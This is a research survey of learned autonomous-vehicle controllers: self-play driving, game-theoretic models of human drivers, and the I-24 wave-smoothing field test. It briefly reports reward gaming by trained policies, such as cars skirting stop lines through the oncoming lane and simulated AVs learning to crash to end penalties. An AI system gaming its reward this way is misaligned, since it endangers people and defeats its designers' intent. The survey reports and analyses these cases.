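Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used PufferDrive to try Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. They trained two kinds of network, a Transformer and a simpler one. The three efforts differ greatly in scale:

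| | Simulated driving | Hardware and time | Network size | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 9,500 years | 8 GPUs, under 10 days | 6 million weights | Variants of 8 synthetic maps |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | About 63 years | 1 consumer GPU, 15 hours | 650,000 weights | Short recorded scenes |
| Sisask and colleagues | 57 years (Transformer), 630 years (simpler network) | 1 data-center GPU, 8–10 days | About 600,000 weights | 436 km of lanes in Tartu |

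On CARLA's standard test routes, Sisask and colleagues' policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The Transformer collided with vehicles and pedestrians at rates broadly similar to Gigaflow's, but lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules. About 84 percent of the red-light violations they examined came from a mismatch in definitions, since CARLA penalizes cars that have crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. In the other 16 percent, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which avoided the training penalty. The reward also included no incentive to stop at stop signs, so the cars usually stopped only to yield to another vehicle.

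Sisask and colleagues did not strictly replicate Gigaflow, since they used less training, smaller networks and different maps. Still, their policies learned to avoid collisions, which they needed to do to earn reward, and failed to learn rules that the reward left out or that they could get around. Sisask and colleagues could not explain why Gigaflow's policies ran so few red lights, since its traffic lights and penalties were apparently similar.

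### How self-play policies do with other drivers

Self-play trains a policy to do well among copies of itself. Such a policy can do poorly among other drivers, as with the two companies whose cars expect different vehicles to yield. Cornelisse and colleagues measured this with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Their plain self-play policy collided in 1.0 percent of cases among its own copies and 2.7 percent among replayed human drivers, where it was at fault in 2.1 percent. Replayed drivers can't react, which makes the test harsher than real traffic, but the policy also tended to squeeze aggressively through narrow gaps. Keeping the policy close to recorded human driving reduced at-fault collisions.

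Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play policy in 1,000 difficult scenes with different kinds of traffic. It scored 59 out of 100 among vehicles controlled by the same kind of self-play policy, 45 among IDM drivers and 37 among replayed drivers. They conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners.

Part of the drop may occur because self-play traffic is easier to drive in. A planner based on the IDM, which had no training partners, also fell from 21 in self-play traffic to 12 in replayed traffic, a slightly larger drop in proportion. The comparison with SMART, a traffic model trained on recordings, supports the paper's conclusion better. The self-play policy scored 47 in SMART traffic, 12 points less than in self-play traffic, while the rule-based PDM-Closed scored slightly more in SMART traffic (30) than in self-play traffic (29).

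### Very many vehicles

With thousands of AVs, a designer can use a mean-field approximation, in which each AV responds only to the population as a whole. The designer guesses how the AVs will be distributed, such as the share on each road, computes one AV's best response to that distribution, and works out the distribution that would result if every AV responded that way. The designer repeats these steps until the resulting distribution matches the guess.

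Suppose 1,000 AVs choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 AVs on it, and route B always takes 15. If the first guess puts 200 AVs on route A, that route takes 12 minutes, so all 1,000 choose it. Route A then takes 20 minutes, so they all choose route B, and they keep switching back and forth. If a smaller share of AVs switches in each round, the numbers can settle at 500 on route A, where both routes take 15 minutes. One AV changes route A's travel time by only 0.01 minutes, so it's reasonable to ignore its effect here, but not in the ramp scene.

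### Testing the result

A designer can check how far a set of policies is from an equilibrium, whichever method produced them, by retraining one AV with the same reward and observations while every other vehicle's policy stays fixed. In the yielding game with a common yielding probability of 87.5 percent, a retrained selfish AV would learn to keep going every time and raise its average reward from −0.94 to −0.5. This gain of 0.44 measures how exploitable the common policy is, and it would be zero if the common probability were 75 percent.

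In a realistic simulation, the designer would run the retraining several times, starting some runs from the current policy and others from scratch, because a single run might get stuck. Measuring a small gain also takes many episodes. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 2, measuring the gain to within about 0.1 takes about 3,200 independent episodes with each policy.

The retrained AV is useful for measurement, but it may drive badly in other traffic. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from outside driving. An agent trained only against one fixed opponent beat that opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, a wider margin than a self-play agent achieved. The agent trained against the fixed opponent lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7.

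Retraining tests, which check whether a policy could do better with its present partners, don't appear to be standard practice in traffic research. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare travel times, Toghi and colleagues count crashes and failed merges, and the large self-play studies report benchmark scores. Distelzweig and colleagues come closest by changing the surrounding traffic, but that tests how well a policy performs with new partners.

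## Should human drivers be players instead of part of the environment?

All of these methods assume that human drivers follow fixed rules. If people instead learn what to expect from AVs and adapt, a policy can do much worse than it did in training.

Suppose an AV passes 20 ramps on each trip and brakes whenever a human driver cuts in, losing three seconds each time. In the simulator, one driver in ten cuts in, so the AV loses six seconds per trip on average. A firmer policy, which keeps the gap closed unless a collision is likely, loses ten seconds, so the designer chooses the gentler one. Local drivers then discover that these cars always brake, and half of them start cutting in. The gentle AV now loses 30 seconds per trip, five times its loss in the simulator and three times what the firm one would lose.

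When drivers act on what they expect AVs to do, driver k's decision rule becomes μ_k(u_k | s, θ_k, π), where π is the AVs' joint policy as the driver understands it. Changing the AVs' policy therefore also changes the transition function P. A designer can add the drivers' expectations to the state, as *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* does, but this requires a model of how people form those expectations.

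### Do people change their driving around AVs?

People react to how an AV moves. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry et al., 2016) tested this with ten licensed drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each of three scenes, the AV earned extra reward if the driver responded in a particular way. It merged in front of the driver to slow them down, straddled two lanes to move them to one side, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Compared with an AV that had no such reward, it shifted people's driving in the intended direction in all three scenes (p < 0.001 in each comparison), though people did not respond exactly as the AV's model predicted.

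This is strong evidence against testing AVs only with replayed recordings, because the recorded drivers never react to the AV. It is weaker evidence against modeling human drivers with a fixed rule, because a rule such as "brake when a car merges in front" would produce the same slowdown.

An AV's behavior can also affect how people treat it. In an experiment with a virtual AV, participants bullied the car less when its policy punished bullying. This comes closer to the change that would undermine a fixed P, since the participants were responding to the car's policy.

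Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of crashes involving AVs in California. In 57 percent of them, a human driver ran into the back of the AV, often because the AV did something the driver hadn't anticipated. This suggests that many drivers had not yet adapted to AVs and expected them to drive like people. But rear-end crashes are also common between human drivers, so the figure means little without a comparable one for human-driven cars. Neither the crash analysis nor the simulator test followed the same drivers over months of sharing the road with AVs, which is how long it might take local drivers to learn that a fleet always brakes.

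### Planning on the driver's reply

Sadigh and colleagues give the human driver a reward function and let the AV plan on the driver's best reply. If a is the AV's plan for the next few time steps and u is the driver's, then:

$$u^*(s, a) = \arg\max_{u} R_H(s, a, u), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a} R_{AV}\big(s, a, u^*(s, a)\big)$$

R_H and R_AV are the driver's and the AV's total rewards over those steps. The AV carries out the first step of its plan, then plans again. To find R_H, the researchers recorded a person driving in the simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that explains the person's choices. The function had terms for lane position, speed, heading and distance from other cars.

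*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview from the same group, calls this a leader–follower game. The AV leads, and the model assumes that the driver can see what the AV is about to do and will treat it as fixed. The researchers justify this assumption by keeping the planning period short.

The assumption gives the AV a considerable advantage. Suppose AV 2 and R reach the merging point together and play the yielding game, in which a vehicle that yields loses 1 and both lose 4 if neither yields. As leader, AV 2 keeps going, R sees this and yields, and AV 2 loses nothing. But if R keeps going because it hasn't noticed AV 2 or expects it to yield, both lose 4. Keeping going is better for AV 2 only if R yields more than 75 percent of the time.

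The driver in this model has goals but is not fully a player, because once R_H is fixed, the reply u* is a fixed function of the state and the AV's plan. The designer can build this reply into the transition function, which makes the AV's problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. But the driver now responds to the AV's next few steps instead of only to the current state.

A single R_H also treats all drivers alike. In a later version, the AV keeps a belief about whether the driver is attentive or distracted and earns extra reward for making that belief more certain. It may then edge toward the next lane just to see whether the driver reacts.

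### Mutual best response

Schwarting and colleagues do not let the AV commit first. They look for a Nash equilibrium among all the drivers, human and autonomous, in which each driver's plan is a best response to the others' plans:

$$u_i^* = \arg\max_{u_i} \sum_t \left[ r_i \cos\varphi_i + r_{\text{others}} \sin\varphi_i \right] \quad \text{with the others' plans fixed at } u_{-i}^*$$

To solve this, the AV needs every driver's reward function and SVO angle φ. It uses reward functions learned from human driving data and estimates the angles as it drives. For each candidate angle, it predicts the driver's path and measures the distance d(φ) between the predicted and actual paths. The likelihood of the angle is proportional to exp(−d(φ)²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as d(φ) grows.

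Suppose AV 2 wants to move into H's lane. A selfish H (φ = 0°) would travel 20 meters in the next second, and a prosocial H (φ = 45°) would slow down and travel 18. H actually travels 18.5 meters. If σ is 1 meter and AV 2 considered both angles equally likely beforehand, it now assigns a 73 percent probability to H being prosocial.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The table shows the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to a model that predicts each driver separately:

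| Model of the drivers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Each driver separately | 1.00 |
| Game with selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best constant SVO angle | 0.821 |
| Game with the angle estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The full method reduced the error by about 25 percent, mostly because of the SVO angles. Treating driving as a game between selfish drivers reduced it by only 5 percent. These results fit psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40 percent are mainly self-interested.

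Letting the angle change during a merge also helped, and merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. A person's willingness to yield may therefore depend on the situation, and a fixed driver type would not capture this even in traffic without AVs. Part of the gain could also come from the flexibility of a changing angle, which can fit each driver more closely.

The recordings show people interacting with other people, so they test how well the model predicts drivers, but not how drivers respond to an AV that uses it. The AV's merges and left turns took place in simulation. The equilibrium also makes the strong assumption that each human driver correctly anticipates the AV's plan, as if they knew its reward function and SVO angle.

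### Level-k drivers

Level-k reasoning asks less of people, because each driver simply assumes that everyone else thinks one step less far. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, built such drivers for a three-lane highway. A level-0 driver brakes when too close to the car ahead, and otherwise keeps the same speed and lane. From there, each level is a best response to traffic one level below:

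$$\pi^{(k)} \in \arg\max_{\pi} J\big(\pi, \pi^{(k-1)}, \dots, \pi^{(k-1)}\big)$$

Reinforcement learning approximates these best responses. Li and colleagues tell each driver only whether up to five nearby cars are close, at a normal distance or far away, and whether they are getting nearer, to imitate what people can judge at a glance. The modeled drivers reason at level 2 at most, because experiments rarely find people who reason at level 3.

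A driver's behavior can reverse from one level to the next. If level-0 drivers keep going in the yielding game, then level-1 drivers yield, and level-2 drivers keep going because they expect others to yield. An AV that mistakes a level-2 driver for a level-1 driver also keeps going, and both lose 4.

Li and colleagues used a mix of 10 percent level-0, 60 percent level-1 and 30 percent level-2 drivers. Sixty percent of these drivers would yield, so the AV would lose 1.6 points on average by keeping going. It would do better to yield for 1 point.

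They used these drivers to test two AV controllers from earlier research, adapted to their highway. One was a leader–follower planner, and the other compared sequences of two actions while assuming that the other cars would hold their speed and lane. Each AV had a safe zone around it, a box 6 meters long and 2 meters wide. No other car entered this zone under either controller when all the other drivers were level-0, but violations were common under both in the mixed traffic. With 20 cars on the road, the second controller had a violation in 31.8 percent of 200-second runs, and tuning two of its settings for safety reduced this only to 27.5 percent.

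Many violations occurred when the AV and another car changed lanes at the same moment, which cannot happen among level-0 drivers because they never change lanes. Both controllers had looked flawless because level-0 drivers follow such a simple fixed rule. But level-1 and level-2 drivers also follow fixed rules once their training ends, so the test shows the value of simulating more varied drivers. It doesn't show the value of simulating drivers who adapt to AVs. The mix of levels may also be wrong for driving, since it comes from an experiment on coordination games.

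### A short-sighted, noisy driver

Wang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Heterogeneous Decision Making in Mixed Traffic*, point to psychological evidence that human decisions are often short-sighted and differ from Nash equilibria. Their human driver knows what the AV will do over the next few steps, looks for the best reply over that period, and makes random errors in choosing it:

$$u = u^*(s, a) + \varepsilon_H, \qquad \hat{u} = u + \varepsilon_{AV}$$

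The AV doesn't know the driver's error, ε_H, in advance, so its prediction û has its own error, ε_AV. For the mathematical analysis, Wang and colleagues assume that the driver looks only one step ahead.

The AV plans L steps ahead and uses an estimate for everything after that. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the return it loses compared with the best policy for the driver's actual behavior:

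$$\text{loss} \le \gamma^L \varepsilon_V + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (V_{\max} + l R_{\max})\, \gamma^l e_l$$

Here ε_V is the average error in the estimate of later rewards, V_max is the largest possible return, R_max is the largest reward in one step, and e_l is the accumulated prediction error after l steps. A longer plan relies less on the estimate, which reduces the first term, but it adds more prediction errors to the sum. If each prediction is off by δ in the same direction, e_l is δ × l(l + 1)/2, so after ten steps the error is 55 times as large as after one.

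For example, when γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, V_max = 10, ε_V = 5 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5.0 with no planning ahead, 4.4 with two steps and 6.2 with five. An AV that plans further ahead can therefore do worse if its model of the driver is poor.

In one calculation by Wang and colleagues, reducing the average prediction error from 0.4 to 0.2 cut the combined losses of the AV and the driver from about 4,000 to 1,800. In another, halving the error in the estimate of later rewards made almost no difference (51.41 against 51.38). They conclude that better predictions of human drivers help far more than better estimates of later rewards. But the two comparisons start from very different losses, so their settings must differ, and the ranking may not hold in general. Both calculations also include only one AV and one modeled driver.

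### Why most tests involve so few people

Once the AV has to predict best responses, each additional human driver makes planning much harder. If each vehicle can choose among five maneuvers at each of four steps, it has 625 possible plans. Two vehicles have about 390,000 combinations, and three have about 244 million. The AV also has to work out how the human drivers will respond to one another. Li and colleagues note that leader–follower solutions become hard to compute with more than three players, especially over several moves.

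Sadigh and colleagues start from one plan and improve it in small steps, which avoids listing all the plans. This method can miss a much better plan, and the AV has to solve the driver's problem again for every plan it tries. They also found it unclear how to extend the model to several human drivers who react to each other.

Level-k drivers are easier to add because each one applies a finished policy to its own observations, which let Li and colleagues simulate up to 30 vehicles. Testing with many live participants would be a separate difficulty because they would all have to drive in the same simulation at once.

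### Conventions that people don't share

Self-play can also handle many vehicles, but the copies of the policy may settle on conventions that people don't follow. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that AVs trained this way have no built-in reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. They may also drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow, because all the other cars respond exactly as they would.

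Designers can add reward terms until the driving looks normal. Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned terms, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. The alternative is to keep the policy close to examples of human driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky first train a reference policy π_H to imitate recorded drivers, and then freeze it. The AVs train in self-play to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\right], \qquad D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid o) \log \frac{\pi_H(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}$$

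The penalty D_KL measures how far the AV's action probabilities are from those of the reference policy, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose the reference policy brakes with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps going. The penalty is 0.83 if the AV brakes with probability 0.2, but only 0.09 if it brakes with probability 0.6. The AV can still depart from human habits when doing so earns enough reward.

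Cornelisse and Vinitsky used 200 recorded scenes, about 30 minutes of driving. They then tested the AVs in 10,000 new scenes, where one vehicle used the policy and all the others replayed their recordings:

| Training | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Plain self-play | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with human data | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |
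| Training against recordings, with human data | 72.7% | 11.4% | 11.9% |

Using human data almost halved the self-play policy's collisions. The 3 percent collision rate in the paper's abstract is for AVs driving among copies of themselves in the scenes they had trained on. AVs trained directly against recordings had even fewer collisions but reached their goals less often.

### Thirty minutes of human data and 60 years of practice

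In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the approach with a much faster simulator. They combined different amounts of human data with about 60 years of simulated driving, and tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. The last three columns are for tests with replayed drivers:

| Human data | Collisions among copies | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
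| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Using thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and using more hardly reduced them further. For comparison, the imitation-based traffic model SMART had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6 percent after training on 52 days of driving.

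The improvement is smaller if one counts every failure. Collisions of any kind and departures from the road add up to 3.3 percent without human data and 3.4 percent with 30 minutes of it. The AVs hit other vehicles less often but left the road more than twice as often. Their collisions did become less severe. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. (The paper also puts 61.6 percent of the plain policy's collisions above 5 miles per hour. Together, these two shares imply an average of at least 2.4 meters per second, but the paper gives 2.1, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.)

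The AVs also drove at a more human pace. Plain self-play policies finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, because discounting rewards them for arriving early. With human data, the average rose to 6.4 seconds, and the policies kept longer following distances and yielded more at intersections.

Both studies use demonstrations only from the vehicle that recorded each scene, because its data are the most accurate. That vehicle is an AV fitted with sensors, although both papers describe its driving as human.

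No live drivers took part in the 2026 tests. The AVs drove among copies of themselves, IDM drivers or replayed recordings, and the recordings could not react. In the 200 most difficult scenes with replayed drivers, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent, partly because some recorded cars cut in too abruptly for the AV to avoid them.

Testing AVs against recorded drivers can also reward the wrong skill. AVs trained directly against recorded drivers had the lowest at-fault rate with such drivers, 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but a rate of 0.8 to 1.2 percent among copies of themselves. They had learned to avoid cars that never react, and did worse when other cars responded to them, as human drivers would.

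## How well do controllers built on this model perform?

Self-play benchmarks mostly measure how well one vehicle drives. Traffic engineers also want to know how much a few AVs can improve travel for everyone else on the road. Much of the research on this question concerns stop-and-go waves, in which cars on a crowded road brake and restart even though nothing blocks the way.

In the experiments in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), 21 people drove around a circular track until stop-and-go waves formed. One car then switched to FollowerStopper, a short hand-written rule that holds a chosen speed and slows down only when the gap ahead becomes too small. The rule starts to slow the car when the gap falls below 6 meters if the gap is steady, or 15 meters if the car is closing in at 3 meters per second. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement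 Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that this one car cut the variance in speed by 50 to 80 percent and fuel use by 20 to 40 percent.

FollowerStopper needs someone to supply the right speed for the traffic. *Flow* (2017) introduced software that lets AVs learn driving rules in a traffic simulator. On a simulated single-lane road, a small neural network without memory removed the waves and outperformed all known model-based controllers, even at traffic densities it had not been trained on. Vinitsky and colleagues later applied the same approach to highway bottlenecks, including a model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge.

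Jang and colleagues also describe a larger test, in a simulated section of Interstate 210 in California. AVs made up 10 percent of the traffic and learned together. Each observed its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and was rewarded for using as little energy as possible. A speed limit of 5 meters per second at the end of the section created the waves. The AVs reduced average fuel use by 25 percent for all vehicles without reducing the number that got through, and did better than FollowerStopper set to 5 meters per second. At other speed limits, the learned controller performed about as well as FollowerStopper set to the correct limit, with the main advantage that it worked without being given the limit.

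### Intersections without signals

Yan and Wu applied multi-agent learning to crossing traffic. The state consists of the position and speed of every vehicle, and each AV chooses one of three accelerations every half second. Each AV observes only the first and last vehicles in its own group (the AV and the human drivers behind it) and a few key vehicles in each of the other lanes. It observes only the speed of these vehicles and their distance to the intersection. All AVs share a reward of 1 point for every vehicle that leaves the road network, minus 5 for every collision. The human drivers follow the IDM with some random variation.

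For comparison, Yan and Wu put traffic signals at the same intersections and tuned them by trial and error, separately for each level of traffic. They treated the tuned signals' performance as the best achievable, because a signal can stop traffic at any moment, while an AV can do so only when it is at the intersection.

At two neighboring intersections with traffic from two directions, AVs came close to this optimum when they made up a third of all vehicles. They did worse at 10 and 15 percent. At 10 percent, the network might contain only three AVs at a time, so there was often none where one was needed. They also did worse at 50 and 100 percent, which Yan and Wu attribute to the difficulty of learning to coordinate up to 30 AVs. Another possible reason is that an AV needs almost nine seconds to reach the speed limit from a standstill, while a human-driven car can do it in five.

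An intersection with traffic from four directions needed more AVs, and traffic flowed much better when AVs made up 50 percent of vehicles than when they made up 33 percent. There are more lanes to control, and each one needs an AV near the front at the right time.

The AVs learned to act as traffic lights, although the reward did not specifically encourage this. One AV stops at the front of its lane and holds back the human drivers behind it while a group from the other direction crosses. The same policies also worked on a grid of nine intersections without further training. They beat ordinary signal timing there but fell further short of the tuned signals.

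The test was easier than a real intersection in some ways. No vehicle turned, and the AVs were evenly spaced, so when a third of the vehicles were AVs, there were never more than two human drivers between one AV and the next. If AVs arrived at random at that share, about one in 60 runs of ten vehicles would contain no AV. Yan and Wu also expect real people to drive differently if AVs herded them through an intersection.

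### Collisions across 14 intersections

*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, extends the idea to a simulated network of 14 intersections. Some have signals with fixed timing, and AVs manage the rest. An AV follows the IDM until it is within 30 meters of an intersection without signals, then a learned policy chooses whether it stops or goes. The policy observes the queue length and delay in each lane, and whether the area where paths cross is occupied. The human drivers follow the IDM throughout.

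An AV's reward for going equals the delay in its lane, and the penalty for stopping is the same size, so the incentive to go grows the longer the lane has waited. A second term is meant to penalize collisions, but as printed it is −1 after a collision and has a negative weight, so a collision would raise the reward. This is probably a misprint, since it would train AVs to collide.

The table shows the percentage of vehicles that collided when 7,897 vehicles used the network, for three of the five layouts:

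| Share of AVs | 12 without signals, 2 with | 8 without, 6 with | 4 without, 10 with | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.48 | 3.14 | 6.89 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.95 | 3.39 | 4.43 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 2.82 |

Collisions were generally rarer when there were more AVs and when AVs managed more of the intersections. The study concludes that AV control is safer than conventional signals, but it never defines its baseline. The baseline's collision rate falls by more than half as the share of AVs rises, so it can't be ordinary human traffic. The tables also don't include a hand-written rule for stopping and going, such as first come, first served, so they can't show whether any sensible rule would have done as well without learning.

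Other results are hard to explain, because two changes that should lower collision rates sometimes raised them. Having a quarter fewer vehicles on the road raised the rate in 7 of the 20 combinations of layout and AV share. Replacing left turns with straight movements raised it in six, including every AV share for the layout with ten unsignalized intersections. Chance in the tests is an unlikely cause, since each setting had 100 test runs with thousands of vehicles. The AVs trained separately for each setting, so some policies may have turned out better than others. Training several policies per setting would show how large that effect is.

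The collision rates are also far higher than would be acceptable in real traffic. With full traffic and left turns allowed, about one vehicle in 170 collided even in the best setting, in a simulation lasting less than 17 minutes. Without left turns, the lowest rate was about one in 650, and with fewer vehicles it was about one in 850. The differences between layouts may indicate which ones produce more conflicts, but the rates themselves don't predict crashes on real roads.

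### Planning with uncertain predictions

In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (June 2026), AVs drive on open roads with two to four lanes. They observe vehicles within a fixed range, choose among the usual five maneuvers, and plan for the worst case within the uncertainty of their predictions about human drivers. The AVs learn to maximize the sum of their individual rewards, which favor efficient travel and penalize collisions and harsh or jerky acceleration.

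The most informative comparison is with MVCM, the rule-based controller that also completed every test episode. It sets a car's speed using data from several vehicles ahead. The table shows average travel time in simulation steps and a measure of how strongly the AVs accelerated and braked, where lower is smoother:

| Road | Travel time, MVCM | Travel time, learned | Acceleration, MVCM | Acceleration, learned |
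|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Three lanes | 34.7 | 31.6 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Four lanes | 25.5 | 21.3 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The learned controller was no faster than MVCM on two lanes, 9 percent faster on three and 16 percent faster on four. Much of the gain may have come from choosing lanes well, since MVCM only governs how a car follows others. The learned controller's advantage in smoothness shrank with more lanes and almost disappeared on four.

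The learned controller looks much safer when compared with other learned controllers. A version of MAPPO completed only 85 percent of episodes on two lanes and 91 percent on three, while AVs that learned independently, without MAPPO's central critic, completed 100 and 96 percent. A critic that sees more during training therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy. These figures need caution because the paper's text says every method completed all the two-lane episodes, which contradicts its table. If there were about 100 episodes per road, as the rounded percentages suggest, even a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

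The experiments also varied the number of AVs while keeping total traffic constant. With five AVs, the uncertainty-aware controller beat MAPPO on both travel time and smoothness. With 20, the difference in travel time was smaller. Predicting human drivers is probably more useful when there are more of them.

When most human drivers were aggressive, the learned controller remained much smoother, but its travel time was 7 percent longer than MVCM's and 15 percent longer than MAPPO's. The AVs were slower because they planned for the worst case, which was most likely in this traffic. The published comparison for this case covers travel time and smoothness but not collisions, so it's unclear whether the extra caution prevented any.

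The aggressive drivers were also fairly mild. They left a minimum gap of 1.6 meters, compared with 2.6 for cautious drivers, and their speed had more random variation. The heaviest traffic was 1,600 vehicles per hour across three lanes, or about 530 per lane, roughly half the flow in Yan and Wu's busiest lanes.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers took wave-smoothing cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville during the morning rush hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars, most of them Nissan Rogues. Software controlled only their speed, and recruited drivers steered. Everyone else on the highway was an ordinary driver.

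The system had two levels. A central server, the Speed Planner, estimated traffic conditions from readings that the fleet sent every second and commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. It sent each car a target speed, and each car then ran its own controller.

The Nissans used the neural network that Jang and colleagues trained. It observed the car's own speed and recent acceleration, the target speed, the current cruise control settings, and whether a vehicle was within about 80 meters ahead. It didn't receive the distance to that vehicle, so that it could work on more types of car. It acted by changing the speed setting of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control and choosing a following gap of 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The cruise control still used its own sensors to keep a safe distance.

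Leaving out constant weights, the reward for each time step was:

$$r = 1 - a^2 - (v - v_{target})^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - I$$

Here a is the AV's acceleration, v its speed, and E_i the fuel vehicle i is using at that moment. The average covers the AV and the simulated human drivers behind it. The last term, I, penalizes following too closely or leaving too large a gap.

Earlier versions of the reward counted only the AV's own fuel use. With these rewards, the simulated AV learned to open huge gaps and sometimes to crash, since a crash ended the penalties. The crashes stopped after the researchers added the fuel use of the 24 drivers behind the AV to the reward and made the simulations longer.

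### Trained alone, then copied

The I-24 controller was a single-agent policy. Jang and colleagues define the problem as a POMDP and train one AV with PPO. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the typical training scene. A lead car replays a speed recording from I-24, the AV follows it, and 24 IDM drivers follow the AV, all in one lane. That paper used four recordings with clear waves, cut into 50-second pieces. For the field test, the researchers copied the finished network to every Nissan. The cars didn't communicate directly, although the Speed Planner gave them some shared information.

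The approach works because each driver in this simulator reacts only to the car ahead, so the first AV affects the second but not the reverse. The first AV's best response is therefore the same whatever the second one does. A designer could compute an equilibrium by starting at the front of the line and working backward, and the policies could never cycle through repeated responses to one another.

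When several AVs run copies of one policy, the second AV meets waves that the first has already reduced. The policy was trained on unreduced waves, so it may no longer be a best response. The loss in performance seems small. Jang and colleagues tested an earlier version of their controller with ten AVs in a line, each followed by 19 simulated human drivers. Speed variation fell from each AV to the next, and fuel economy improved by 12.7 percent across all 200 vehicles.

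The field test shows that researchers can build and deploy a fleet controller without solving the full multi-agent problem. The test didn't include a jointly trained controller, so it leaves open whether the multi-agent model would have helped. On a road with several lanes, two AVs side by side could slow all the traffic behind them, while staggered AVs might leave room to pass. An AV trained alone in a single lane can't learn to avoid this. In the ramp scene, each AV affects the other, because if either one adjusts, the other doesn't need to.

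According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, single-agent training also takes less computation, is simpler, and matches real driving well, since an AV on the road can't see other road users' intentions.

### Learned and hand-written controllers in simulation

Before the field test, Jang and colleagues compared several learned controllers with a family of hand-written ones called Microaccel. AVs made up 4 percent of the simulated traffic. The table shows how much less fuel all vehicles used per mile than in traffic with only IDM drivers. It includes two Microaccel versions and the learned controller that the researchers chose for the road, and the ranges cover two versions of the Speed Planner:

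| Simulated traffic | Microaccel A | Microaccel F | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 4.0–4.9% | 1.1–1.3% | 2.9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | 9.3–10.7% | 12.2–14.9% | 17.5–23.0% |
| Free-flowing | 14.5% | 15.7–15.8% | About 0 |

In the stop-and-go wave, the learned controller saved 3 to 11 percentage points more fuel than the better hand-written version. At the bottleneck, Microaccel A saved more fuel than the learned controller, although the learned controller let slightly more vehicles through. The hand-written controllers saved a lot of fuel in free-flowing traffic, but traffic moved 12 to 15 percent slower, while the learned controller kept it at its normal speed.

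The learned controller combines two networks, using a simple hand-written rule to switch between them at 60 miles per hour. The researchers added this rule because the low-speed network saved the most fuel in the wave but slowed free-flowing traffic by 28 to 34 percent. The comparison used very few recordings of lead cars, so differences of a point or two could easily change with other recordings.

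### What happened on the highway

A system of 276 cameras followed every vehicle along 4.2 miles of the highway and recorded about 600,000 partial trajectories each morning. It was hard to work out what traffic would have been like without the AVs, because traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison, and it rained or stormed on the one day without AVs.

Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles on the same mornings by how far they were behind the nearest active AV. Vehicles close behind an AV varied less in speed and used less fuel at any given moment. For slower traffic on the last day, their measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 meters behind an AV and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 meters behind.

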